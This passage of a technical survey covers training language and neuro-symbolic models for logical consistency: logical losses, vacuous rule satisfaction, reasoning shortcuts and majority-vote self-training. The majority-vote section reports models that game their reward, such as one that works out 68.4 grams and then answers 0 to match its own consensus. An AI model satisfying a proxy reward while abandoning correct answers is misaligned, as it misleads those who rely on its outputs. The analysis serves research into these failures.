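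| Transitivity violations, all triples | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Transitivity violations, where the rule applied | 15.2% | 4.2% |
| Accuracy on SNLI, a standard test | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on MultiNLI, another standard test | 84.0% | 84.2% |

The logical losses removed most of the contradictions but left accuracy almost unchanged. Even with only 1% of the labelled examples, a model trained with these losses had fewer violations than a model trained without them on all the examples. But its accuracy on SNLI was 80.6%, about ten points below the accuracy with all the labels.

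Much of the fall in symmetry violations happened because the rule applied less often. In one run, the share of pairs that the model called a contradiction in at least one order fell from 26.8% to 5.3%. If the model had broken the rule in the same proportion of those pairs as before, violations would still have fallen from 16.1% of all pairs to 3.2%. They actually fell to 1.3%, so the model also became more consistent where the rule applied.

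The model now labelled 84% of the pairs "neutral", up from 60%. That label may have been right for many of them, since Li and colleagues had paired captions of different images at random within a topic. Nobody had labelled these pairs, so we cannot tell how many of the changed answers were improvements.

The labelled examples kept the model from going further in this direction. Without labels, the logical losses could push every answer to "neutral", which satisfies both rules perfectly. Giving the logical losses too much weight also reduced accuracy on held-out labelled examples. Li and colleagues chose the weights by that accuracy, which partly explains why improving consistency did not reduce it.

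### Training on facts and rules together

In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) used the −log(probability) loss to train Macaw on the BeliefBank data, and called the resulting models LoCo-LMs. They trained on the 1,072 labelled facts about seven animals and plants and tested on 12,636 facts about 85 others. The general rules were the same in training and testing, so a model could learn from daffodils that flowers are mortal and then apply this to roses.

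In the main experiment, the researchers trained only on the 796 facts that serve as the condition of some rule. The model had to use the rules to work out the other 276 facts, which appear only as conclusions. Further experiments used random samples of all 1,072 facts for training. The researchers compared LoCo-LM with ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled facts without the rules.

| Method | Labelled facts used in training | F1, all test facts | F1, conclusions only | Consistency |
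|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw without further training | None | 81% | 90% | 83% |
| ConCoRD | None | 91% | | 91% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 796 conditions | 3% | 1% | 72% |
| LoCo-LM | 796 conditions | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Random 5% (about 54) | 72% | 78% | 82% |
| LoCo-LM | Random 5% (about 54) | 81% | 83% | 92% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Random 10% (about 107) | 91% | 97% | 90% |
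| LoCo-LM | Random 10% (about 107) | 89% | 97% | 93% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Random 75% (about 804) | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| LoCo-LM | Random 75% (about 804) | 95% | 99% | 98% |

LoCo-LM did far better than ordinary fine-tuning when both trained on the 796 conditions, but the comparison favored LoCo-LM. About 90% of the facts are false, and the ordinarily fine-tuned model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. It also received no information about the conclusions, while LoCo-LM could derive them from the rules. A fairer baseline would have used the rules to label the conclusions and then fine-tuned on those labels as usual. According to the formula above, this should have nearly the same effect as the logical loss wherever the condition is known to be true.

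When the random sample included some conclusions, ordinary fine-tuning soon caught up with LoCo-LM. With about 107 facts, its F1 was slightly higher than LoCo-LM's. With about 804, it also matched LoCo-LM's consistency without training on any rules, and its results were close to what LoCo-LM achieved with 796 conditions and the rules. The rules roughly substituted for labelled conclusions, which is useful when rules are easier to obtain than labels.

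In the results for 5% of the facts, training made the model more consistent but no more accurate. LoCo-LM's consistency was 92%, compared with 83% for Macaw without further training, but both had an F1 of 81% on all test facts. On the conclusions alone, LoCo-LM's F1 was 7 points lower than Macaw's.

Consistency did carry over to animals and plants absent from the training data. But the test labels again came partly from the rules, so a model that had learned the rules would score well even where the rules have exceptions. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari later reported in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2025) that the method can enforce several kinds of rule at once and that its benefits extend to similar facts in other datasets.

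A recent test outside language models suggests that the usefulness of a logical loss depends on how much the rules exclude. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) applied the same loss to 18 prediction tasks, using rules written by language models. When the rules were equivalent to the correct ones, F1 changed by an average of 0 to 2 points, depending on which model had written them. The improvement for sudoku was 11 to 15 points.

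The rules of sudoku exclude almost every way of filling in the grid, so they greatly narrow down the right answer, whereas "If it is a flower, it is mortal" excludes only one of four combinations of true and false. On some of the other tasks, networks trained without the loss already obeyed the rules more than 98% of the time, so there was little to correct.

### Training on one logical form and testing on others

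Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, studied whether a model gives the same answer when its premises change form but keep their meaning. One rewriting rule they used, material implication, turns "if it rains, the match stops" into the logically equivalent "either it does not rain, or the match stops". They also used De Morgan's laws, which turn "not both A and B" into "not A, or not B", and double negation.

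The first test covered three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. The models changed their answers on 21% to 38% of the problems when the premises were rewritten with a mixture of these rules. When they answered the original problems twice, their answers changed about 20 percentage points less often. Explaining the rewriting rules in the prompt raised Gemini's accuracy on the rewritten problems from 67.7% to 70.4% but lowered Qwen's from 66.9% to 66.1%.

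Some of these changes may have come from ambiguous English. The rewritten premises had the form "It is not the case that it rains, or the match stops." A reader could take "It is not the case that" to deny both clauses, meaning that it does not rain and the match does not stop. A model that read the premise this way could give a different answer without contradicting itself.

Forcing the answers to agree would not necessarily have made them more accurate. o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% of the problems between two rewritten versions, and from wrong to right on 10.8%. Replacing all its answers to one version with its answers to the other would have changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

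Liu and colleagues' own method, LoGIST, gives a language model a second description of the premises. A program converts a formal version of the premises into a decision diagram, a flowchart that branches on one basic fact at a time until it reaches "true" or "false". If the program takes the facts in a fixed order and merges duplicate parts, equivalent premises produce the same diagram. A small network turns the diagram into a list of numbers, which feeds into several layers of the language model. The researchers trained this network beforehand to produce similar numbers for diagrams with the same structure and different numbers for diagrams with different structures.

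The LoGIST experiments used two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and Qwen2.5 with 3 billion. In the main experiment, the models were trained on 1,500 problems with ordinary "if-then" premises, then tested on 900 new problems in both their original and rewritten forms. The table gives the results for Llama without and with LoGIST. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning methods, which in this experiment rewarded the model only for a correct final answer. Supervised training used written solutions.

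| Measure | Supervised training | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed under material implication | 25.7%, 20.1% | 31.5%, 15.3% | 38.1%, 19.9% |
| Accuracy on problems rewritten by material implication | 58.8%, 60.4% | 61.4%, 65.5% | 60.8%, 65.4% |
| Accuracy on the original form | 68.3%, 69.3% | 71.0%, 70.8% | 70.2%, 73.0% |
| Accuracy on FOLIO, problems written by experts | | 60.6%, 64.5% | 62.1%, 65.0% |
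| Accuracy on ProverQA, another set of logic problems | 59.8%, 63.8% | 56.8%, 60.2% | 62.6%, 65.2% |

LoGIST made the language model's answers more consistent on forms it had not seen in training. It also improved accuracy on those forms, but by much less. With PPO, the share of changed answers fell by 16 points, while accuracy rose by 4 points on the rewritten problems and stayed about the same on the original ones.

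Accuracy also rose outside the synthetic problems, by 3 to 4 points for Llama and usually by 1 or 2 points for Qwen. ProverQA has 500 test problems, so Llama's gains there amount to 13 to 20 more correct answers. Liu and colleagues retrained the language model on each new dataset and left only the network that encodes the diagrams unchanged, so these results do not show that a language model trained only on synthetic problems could solve the other kinds.

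The models with and without LoGIST trained on the same problems and correct answers, so extra labels cannot explain the difference. The training also did not reward agreement between different versions of a problem. But in the main tests, LoGIST was given a correct formal version of every problem, which an ordinary user could not provide. When an untrained copy of Llama wrote the formal versions instead, only 74% of those for the mixed rewrites had the right structure. GRPO still kept most of its gain on these problems, with an accuracy of 65.6%, compared with 66.8% with correct formal versions and 62.7% without LoGIST.

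Liu and colleagues found that writing the diagram out as text in the prompt was not enough to produce the gain. Supervised training with this text gave about the same accuracy on the mixed rewrites as training without it, and the share of changed answers rose from 19.0% to 21.3%. LoGIST also needed the preliminary training on the structure of diagrams. Without that step, Qwen's accuracy on the mixed rewrites under GRPO was 59.5%, compared with 59.0% without LoGIST and 62.0% with the full method. The benefit seems to come from learning which differences in wording leave the logic unchanged.

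Some of the contradictions that LoGIST removed became consistent errors. If, with PPO, one of the two answers was right whenever they differed, the reported figures imply that the share of problems with both versions answered correctly rose from about 50% to 60%, while the share with the same wrong answer to both rose from about 18% to 24%. The share with matching wrong answers must have risen even without this assumption, provided that the accuracy and consistency figures come from the same runs.

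## How a model can satisfy the rules without learning what they mean

A logical loss falls whenever a model's answers obey a rule more closely, even if the model achieves this by giving wrong answers. For example, a model can satisfy "if P then Q" vacuously by denying P when P is true. Systems that derive their final answers from intermediate concepts can also take reasoning shortcuts, where the final answers are right and obey the rules but the concepts have the wrong meanings. The violation rate can be zero in both cases.

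### Why training tends to deny the condition

If a model gives probability p to P and q to Q, the −log(probability) loss for "if P then Q" is −log(1 − p(1 − q)), where p(1 − q) is the probability that the rule fails. Its gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes with each probability, are

∂loss/∂p = (1 − q) / (1 − p(1 − q))

∂loss/∂q = −p / (1 − p(1 − q))

The signs mean training can reduce the loss by lowering p or raising q. The denominators are the same, so the relative speeds depend only on 1 − q and p. Training lowers p faster than it raises q when 1 − q is greater than p, that is, when p + q is below 1.

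For example, a model trained on the rule "if it is iron, it is metal" might see a sample of iron and give 0.6 to "iron" and 0.1 to "metal". The gradient sizes are 0.9/0.46 ≈ 1.96 for "iron" and 0.6/0.46 ≈ 1.30 for "metal", so training mainly makes the model less confident that the sample is iron, even though its mistake was about metal.

If training adjusted only the probabilities of "iron" (p) and "metal" (q), directly and in very small steps, with no other data, p² − (1 − q)² would stay constant. Starting from 0.6 for "iron" and 0.1 for "metal", the model would end at 0 and about 0.33. The loss would be zero, but both answers would be wrong. Starting from 0.9 and 0.3, it would end at about 0.57 and 1, so both answers would be right. The same true rule can therefore help or harm, depending on the model's starting probabilities.

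Real networks usually compute a score for each statement and convert it into a probability with a logistic function. The gradients for the scores have the same threshold, p + q = 1, but the imbalance can be larger. In the iron example, training lowers the score for "iron" four times as fast as it raises the score for "metal".

Examples to which the rule is irrelevant add to the problem. Suppose the model gives a piece of wood a probability of 0.05 for both "iron" and "metal". The gradient is then about 1.00 in size for "iron" and 0.05 for "metal", so training mainly lowers the probability of "iron". That is correct for wood, but the same network also classifies iron, and training on thousands of pieces of wood can lead it to classify nothing as iron.

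He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, call this tendency implication bias. Their loss uses a different outer function but the same expression, 1 − p + pq, so the ratio of the gradients is the same. They demonstrated the bias on artificial data in which every blue object was a circle and every circle was blue. The model received shape labels and one rule linking "blue" and "circle", but no colour labels. It predicted the colours correctly at first, but after training with the rule it no longer called anything blue. In one version it also got shapes wrong, despite having labels for them.

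### Remedies for vacuous satisfaction

The remedy proposed by He and colleagues gives less weight to examples that already have a low loss, since many of these are irrelevant to the rule. One version ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold, another squares each loss, and a third does both. Squaring multiplies each gradient by twice the loss. The loss is about 0.05 for the wood and 0.78 for the iron, so the wood's influence relative to the iron's falls by a factor of about 16. Within the iron example, however, p still falls faster than q rises, because squaring multiplies both gradients by the same number.

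The benefit depended on the rules. In one test, photographs of ten kinds of object stood for the digits 0 to 9 and formed addition equations. With one labelled photograph per class, accuracy was 19% with the ordinary biased loss, 68% with the −log(probability) loss and 86% with the best reweighted loss. In another test, the rules linked classes to broader groups, as in "if it is a shark, it is a fish". With ten labels per class, accuracy was 45.2% without rules, 44.5% with the biased loss and 45.6% with the best reweighted loss. An addition rule can determine a missing digit, but knowing that a picture shows a fish is not enough to identify the kind of fish. He et al. add that the bias may do no harm if the rules are complete, labels are plentiful and the training method is robust.

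Another possible remedy is to replace "if P then Q" with "P if and only if Q", so that a model can no longer satisfy the rule by denying P when Q is true, but He and colleagues found that this did not help when rules were missing. If the only rule about fish were that all sharks are fish, the new version would imply that all fish are sharks.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, changed the loss. They tested the new loss on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after removing the labels from every 6. To teach the model to recognise 6s, they used the rule "if the picture looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6". The table shows some of their results, with "Rule satisfied" and "6s recognised" given as shares of the 6s in the test set.

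| Training method | Rule satisfied | 6s recognised | Accuracy on all digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 27.4% | 0% | 89.4% |
| DL2, an earlier logical loss | 91.3% | 0% | 89.3% |
| −log(probability) loss | 97.0% | 0% | 85.5% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.9% | 97.7% | 98.8% |

All five earlier methods in the comparison satisfied the rule more often than the network trained without it, but none recognised a single 6. The networks trained with these methods had learned not to classify an upside-down 6 as a 9.

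Li and colleagues' method treats the rule as "not P, or Q" and gives each half a penalty equal to the distance between a probability and its target. In the iron example, the penalty is 0.6 for "not iron" and 0.9 for "metal". The loss is a weighted average of the two penalties, with weights that add up to 1 and change during training. With equal weights, the loss affects the probabilities p and q equally, even when p + q is below 1. But once the weights settle, the half with the lower penalty, here "not iron", gets all the weight. The method can therefore still end in vacuous satisfaction if the model's other training does not raise the probability of the correct half before the weights settle.

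A later comparison suggests that this is a real risk. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, repeated the experiment with a different training set-up, using 10,000 examples and five passes through the data. Li and colleagues' method recognised none of the 6s. This shows that the remedy can fail when the training conditions change, although it does not refute the original experiment.

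Takemura and Inoue's own method converts the rules into matrices and penalises the model for any violation it calculates. For "if P then Q", the violation is roughly p − q, or zero if q is larger. In the iron example it is 0.5, and lowering p reduces it no faster than raising q. The method recognised 92.3% of the 6s when 6 was the unlabelled digit, and 65.6% of the 9s when 9 was. DeepStochLog, an older system that combines neural networks with probabilistic grammars, did better on both, at 97.7% and 96.2%.

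Takemura and Inoue attribute their method's success partly to a one-to-one link between the network's outputs and the statements in the rules. As they acknowledge, this cannot be the whole explanation, because NeurASP also has such a link and recognised none of the 6s. Their set-up also made the task easier, because every unlabelled picture showed the missing digit and so the rule was relevant to all of them.

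### Right labels from wrong concepts

Reasoning shortcuts arise in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit logic. The network converts an image into concepts, such as "red light" or "the digit 3", and a logical program derives a label from them. Developers usually provide only the correct labels during training and hope that the rules will force the network to learn the intended concepts.

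In two-bit XOR, a model can predict every label correctly while misreading every digit. Each input consists of two pictures, each showing a 0 or a 1. The label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the model uses one detector for both pictures, and it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Reversing both digits does not change whether they differ, so the labels are still correct.

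Now someone reuses the detector for AND, where the label is 1 only if both digits are 1.

| True digits | Digits the detector reports | XOR label, correct and predicted | AND label, correct and predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

A system whose detector reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 is right on all four inputs for XOR but on only two of four for AND. More XOR examples would not have prevented this error, because the reversed detector already leads to the right answer on every XOR input. A consistency check on the XOR system would not have revealed the error either, since each label follows correctly from the digits the detector reports.

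*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious example. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees either one makes the right decision every time. Suppose the same network controls an emergency vehicle, which may go through a red light if no pedestrian is in the road. The vehicle could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on. The first car's explanations would also be wrong, because it would cite a red light when it had stopped for a person. A formal proof that the car always stops when it detects a pedestrian would be of little use if the network's "pedestrian" concept did not correspond to actual pedestrians.

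### Where reasoning shortcuts come from

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that achieves the best possible score on the training labels but does not match the true concepts. They identify four causes:

- The rules allow the same label to follow from different concepts, as XOR does.
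- The training data omit combinations of concepts that would expose the mistake.
- The training objective rewards correct labels, whatever the concepts.
- The network is flexible enough to learn the wrong assignment.

Missing data can let a system get sums right while misreading the digits. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives an example in which a system learns to read digits from pictures of 0 and 1 labelled with the sum 1, and pictures of 0 and 2 labelled with the sum 2. The system can read the digits correctly, or it can read 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1. The second reading also gives the right sums, since 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2. Adding a pair of 0s labelled with the sum 0 would rule out the second reading, which would give 1 + 1 = 2 for that pair.

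*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) explains shortcuts as symmetries of the rules. A symmetry is a way of exchanging the concepts' values that leaves every rule satisfied. In XOR, exchanging 0 and 1 is a symmetry. In another example, a system must assign the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four kinds of picture, using each value once. The rules require only that the values assigned to the pictures of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and that those assigned to the pictures of 1 and 2 do too. Eight assignments satisfy both rules, and seven of them are shortcuts.

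Takemura and colleagues prove that, if each value belongs to exactly one kind of picture, shortcuts can be ruled out only when no exchange of two values satisfies the rules. They also show that this condition is not sufficient. Suppose three kinds of picture should have the values 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each value to be one more than the last, counting 0 as the number after 2. Exchanging any two values breaks a rule, but adding one to each gives 1, 2 and 0, which satisfies them all.

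The structure of the symmetry determines how many concept labels are needed to remove the shortcuts. In the example with three values, revealing one value fixes the other two. In the example with four pictures, one label is not enough because the two sums are separate. If the system learns that the picture of 1 has the value 1, the picture of 2 must have the value 2, but the values of the other two pictures could still be exchanged until one of them is also labeled.

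### What the remedies achieve and cost

One way to compare remedies is to count the readings that give the right label for every input. The table gives these counts for XOR with two and three digits. With three digits, the label is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Each count includes the correct reading, so a count of 1 means there are no shortcuts.

| How the network reads the pictures | Two digits | Three digits |
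|---|---|---|
| All pictures together | 16 | 65,536 |
| All pictures together, with reconstruction | 4 | 576 |
| A separate detector for each picture | 2 | 4 |
| One detector shared by all pictures | 2 | 1 |

Reconstruction requires a second network to recreate the original inputs from the concepts. This prevents the first network from giving two different inputs the same concepts, and it needs no extra labels. But the first network can still consistently swap the concepts of inputs that share a label, because the swap loses no information. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato and colleagues trained a network on three-digit XOR with and without reconstruction, and it learned a shortcut both times.

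Treating objects separately removes far more shortcuts. A network that reads all the pictures together can interpret one digit differently depending on the others, but a detector that sees only one picture at a time cannot. Using the same detector for every picture also ensures that a digit is read the same way wherever it appears. With three digits, this leaves only the correct reading, because reversing all three also reverses the label, but with two digits the reversed reading remains possible. This approach requires inputs that designers can divide into objects, which is easy for rows of digits and harder for a street scene.

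Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but a network can need many of them. If it reads three binary digits together, excluding every shortcut takes concept labels for all eight combinations of digits, or for six of them with reconstruction. The number of labels grows in proportion to the number of combinations, which exceeds a million for 20 binary digits. Treating the objects separately reduces the number of labels needed. With a separate detector for each picture, three-digit XOR needs only two labels, one each for two of the three detectors.

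Training on several tasks that share the same concepts can replace some of these labels. If the shared detector learns XOR and AND together, the reversed reading fails on AND and only the correct one remains. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* suggests a similar approach for digits, training on both their sum and their product. This requires a second set of labels, and the second task must break the symmetry of the first. Training on XOR and its opposite, "the digits are the same", would not help because the reversed reading satisfies both.

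If none of these remedies is available, the system can still express uncertainty about its concepts. When the true digits are 0 and 1, an XOR system could give a probability of 50% to "0, 1" and 50% to "1, 0". The label would still be certain, and users could see that they shouldn't rely on the digits. Many neuro-symbolic systems cannot do this because they treat the concepts as independent. If each digit has a 50% chance of being 1, all four combinations have a probability of 25%, so the correct XOR label gets a probability of only 50%. Training therefore pushes such a system to commit to one reading, which may be the wrong one. Takemura and colleagues cite 2025 work by van Krieken and colleagues that demonstrates this effect.

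*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives an overview of these methods, including one that trains several networks and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. This takes more computation and does not identify the right concepts, but it can indicate which ones to label. Marconato and colleagues conclude that finding effective remedies without requiring much labelling is still an open problem.

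### When rules identify the right concepts

Correct rules identify the concepts if only one reading that the network could learn gives the right label for every combination of concepts in the training data. For this result, Marconato and colleagues also assume that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. Under these assumptions, every model with the best possible score is a mixture of readings that always give the right label, so if only one such reading exists, the model must use it.

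The condition is strict for a network that processes the whole input together without restriction, because each label must follow from only one combination of concepts. A sum of 0 meets this condition because both digits must be 0, but a sum of 5 does not, since it could come from 2 and 3 or from 1 and 4. Restricting the network can make weaker rules sufficient, as the shared detector does for three-digit XOR.

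Takemura and colleagues found no simple test that guarantees the rules have only one reading, but a solver can search for a second reading, called a shortcut, before training begins. The search is hard in the worst case, but it took less than a second on eight benchmark tasks. The solver found one shortcut in two-digit XOR. In two driving tasks with 21 concepts each, it reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. Each driving task used only a few artificial examples, so a full training set might exclude many of these shortcuts.

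A program then tried to remove the shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one concept at a time. The digit tasks required fixing only one or two concepts, while one driving task required fixing all 21. In the other driving task, the program failed to remove all the shortcuts.

Even when the rules allow only one reading, training may not find it. Takemura and Inoue tested this with four equations for handwritten digits: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These equations determine 0 and 1 but allow two wrong readings of the other digits. For example, a network could read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading. The table shows how accurately several systems read the digits 0 to 4 with different sets of equations.

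| System | Four equations | With 0 + 2 = 2 added | With 0 + 2 = 2, 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| −log(probability) loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| NeurASP, general rule for addition | 41.0% | 41.1% | 99.5% |
| NeurASP, list of allowed digit pairs | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |

With the original equations, the best systems scored about what a network would get by reading 0 and 1 correctly and misreading the other three digits, as both shortcuts do. The fifth equation removed the ambiguity, but only one system in the table then read nearly all the digits correctly. Takemura and Inoue's method needed two more equations, both logically redundant, to reach 99.5%.

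Shortcuts cannot explain the lowest scores. Any reading of the digits that satisfies the equations gets 0 and 1 right, which would give an accuracy of about 40%. DeepProbLog and the −log(probability) loss scored far below this, so they had probably failed to fit the equations. The comparison between systems is also somewhat uneven, because the rules that Takemura and Inoue print for their method require a sum of 5 to come from a 2 and a 3, not from any two digits with that sum. This gives their method extra information about the concepts, although it did not prevent the errors with the original four equations.

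## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Logical losses need written rules, while majority-vote training uses neither rules nor labels. It rewards a language model for giving the answer it gives most often. This encourages stability over repeated samples, which is a weaker property than logical compatibility between different questions. But researchers have measured its effects closely, and their results show what can happen when a model is trained to agree with itself.

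### How majority-vote training works

*TTRL* (2025), short for "test-time reinforcement learning", describes an early version of the method:

1. Sample many answers to a question (64 in TTRL).
2. Treat the most frequent final answer as the correct one.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each sampled answer that matches it, and 0 to the others.
4. Adjust the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
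5. Repeat with the updated model.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. Each 12 gets a reward of 1 and each other answer gets 0, so the average reward is 5/8, or 0.625. The reward for each 12 is 0.375 above the average and the reward for each other answer is 0.625 below it, so training makes 12 more likely. If the correct answer is 15, training with the true label would have made 12 less likely. Once all eight samples agree, every reward equals the average, and the question no longer changes the model.

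A vote is often more accurate than a single answer. If a model is right in 60% of its samples on a yes-or-no question, the majority of 64 samples is right about 95% of the time, but if it is right in only 40%, the majority is right about 5% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if every wrong answer gets fewer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that the reward will remain useful as long as the vote is better than a single answer at each stage of training.

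### Gains followed by collapse

TTRL trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from the MATH-500 benchmark without using the benchmark's answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that the most frequent of 64 answers was right on 66.4% of the problems before training and 85.2% afterwards. Single answers improved even more, from 46.7% correct to an average above the original majority vote's 66.4%.

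Longer training can undo such gains. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training with true labels on three sets of competition problems. Later, the model's accuracy fell while its agreement with itself, which was the reward, kept rising, so someone without labels would not have seen the decline.

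He and colleagues varied the randomness of the samples, the number of samples, the batch size and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly all the settings eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also found sharp declines in three Qwen models after majority-vote training. Its own method, which also uses votes on reworded questions, remained stable.

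How long the rewards stay accurate depends heavily on the starting model. In another comparison by He and colleagues, the rewards for a basic Llama model had become almost entirely wrong by step 40, and those for a basic Qwen model by step 200. For a Qwen model with earlier training on reasoning, more than 80% of the rewards were still correct at the end. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from training with true labels. He and colleagues present the time to collapse as a way to choose models without labels, but they define collapse by the accuracy of the rewards, which requires labels to measure.

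In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, it was asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All its samples gave 0 as the final answer, so it received the full reward both times.

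The reward compared only final answers, so it did not penalise the contradiction between the model's reasoning and its answer. Checking for consistency between questions could also have caught the problem. If asked for the total mass of the sucrose solution, a model that always answers 0 would say 0, which contradicts the 100 grams of water stated in the question.

In the main comparison by Rahman and colleagues, only models specialised in mathematics benefited from majority-vote training. The method also worked for a basic Llama model after they trained it on written solutions with explicit reasoning, and it worked better after extra training on 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text. They kept only solutions with correct final answers, so this success also depended on outside information about correctness.

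### How a question settles on one answer

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) attributes the collapse to the way majority-vote training raises the probability of the most likely answer to each question towards 100%, whether or not that answer is right.

He and colleagues calculate how fast this happens. If each round of training reached the best trade-off between its reward and its penalty for change, it would multiply the odds of the leading answer by a constant. With a constant of 2, an answer that starts at a probability of 40% (odds of 2 to 3) would rise to 57%, 73% and 84% over three rounds (odds of 4 to 3, 8 to 3 and 16 to 3). Real updates are smaller, but the probability still approaches 100% if the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely.

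A related experiment followed this process on 25 mathematics problems, training a separate copy of the model on each one. The reward was based on the model's confidence in its answer instead of a vote. Training changed the model's preferred answer from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

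The initial favourite does not always win, because each vote uses a limited number of samples. If two answers are almost equally likely, a few votes can put the second ahead by chance, and the reward then increases its lead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability of this for single-token answers, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test.

A language model gives each possible answer a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Let g be the initial gap between the scores of the two leading answers. If training could adjust each score separately, in small steps, the runner-up would win with a probability of about

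P(Z > g / (σ√η))

Here Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution, η is the step size, and σ measures how much the randomness of the votes affects the race. With no gap, each answer wins half the time. In one simulation, the runner-up won 30% of the time, so the gap was about 0.52 times σ√η. Cutting the step size to a quarter would double the ratio of the gap to σ√η and reduce the runner-up's chance to about 15%. Smaller steps therefore favour the initial leader, even if it is wrong.

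In a real network, the same parameters affect all the scores, so an update that makes an unpopular answer less likely can also lower the score of one of the leaders. This "spillover" adds a shift B to the gap:

P(Z > (g + B) / (σ√η))

If B is negative, the initial runner-up can be the more likely winner. Hwang and colleagues estimate B and σ from the model's initial scores and from how its parameters affect those scores. A formula without B could match the results only by assuming steps 12 to 40 times their actual size.

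They tested the theory on two small Qwen models and a small Llama model, using 500 ten-option questions per model from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 questions. In the main experiments, they trained a separate copy of the model on each question until one answer letter reached 95% probability. Before each run, they predicted the winning letter with a simulation that used the model's initial parameters and included spillover. The predictions had Brier scores 0.057 to 0.084 better than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, although the predicted probabilities were somewhat too extreme for some models and too cautious for another.

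Spillover also occurs between questions. Hwang and colleagues trained models on sets of 2 to 64 questions at once. In sets of 64, the initial leader won on 68% of the questions, compared with 83% without shared training. The simulation had predicted 67%, and it also accurately predicted how shared training would change how often each letter won. In the sets trained for 300 steps, 1,792 questions still settled on an answer, and none later changed.

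The theory covers only cases where a model chooses from a fixed list of single-token answers. Hwang and colleagues leave open whether similar formulas can predict the outcome when a model reasons at length before answering.

### Why errors on different questions can cancel out

If training only made each question's most common answer more likely, single answers could become about as accurate as the original majority vote, but hardly more so. In the TTRL experiment, single answers became more accurate than that vote, so the model must have learned something from one question that helped it with others.

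Wilson and colleagues measured this effect in Qwen3-4B. They trained one copy with majority-vote rewards and another with true labels, using the same 256 problems at each step. Almost none of their 134 hardest test problems appeared in the training data. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as new samples from the same model would have produced by chance. Only 4.4% of the initially correct majority answers became wrong.

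They attribute this to the way training combines the questions in a batch. Each question produces a gradient, a list of numbers giving the change to make to each of the model's parameters. Training adds up the gradients of all the questions in the batch and makes one combined change. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question. A wrong label therefore had little effect on its own question, and the outcome depended on how the errors in the batch added up.

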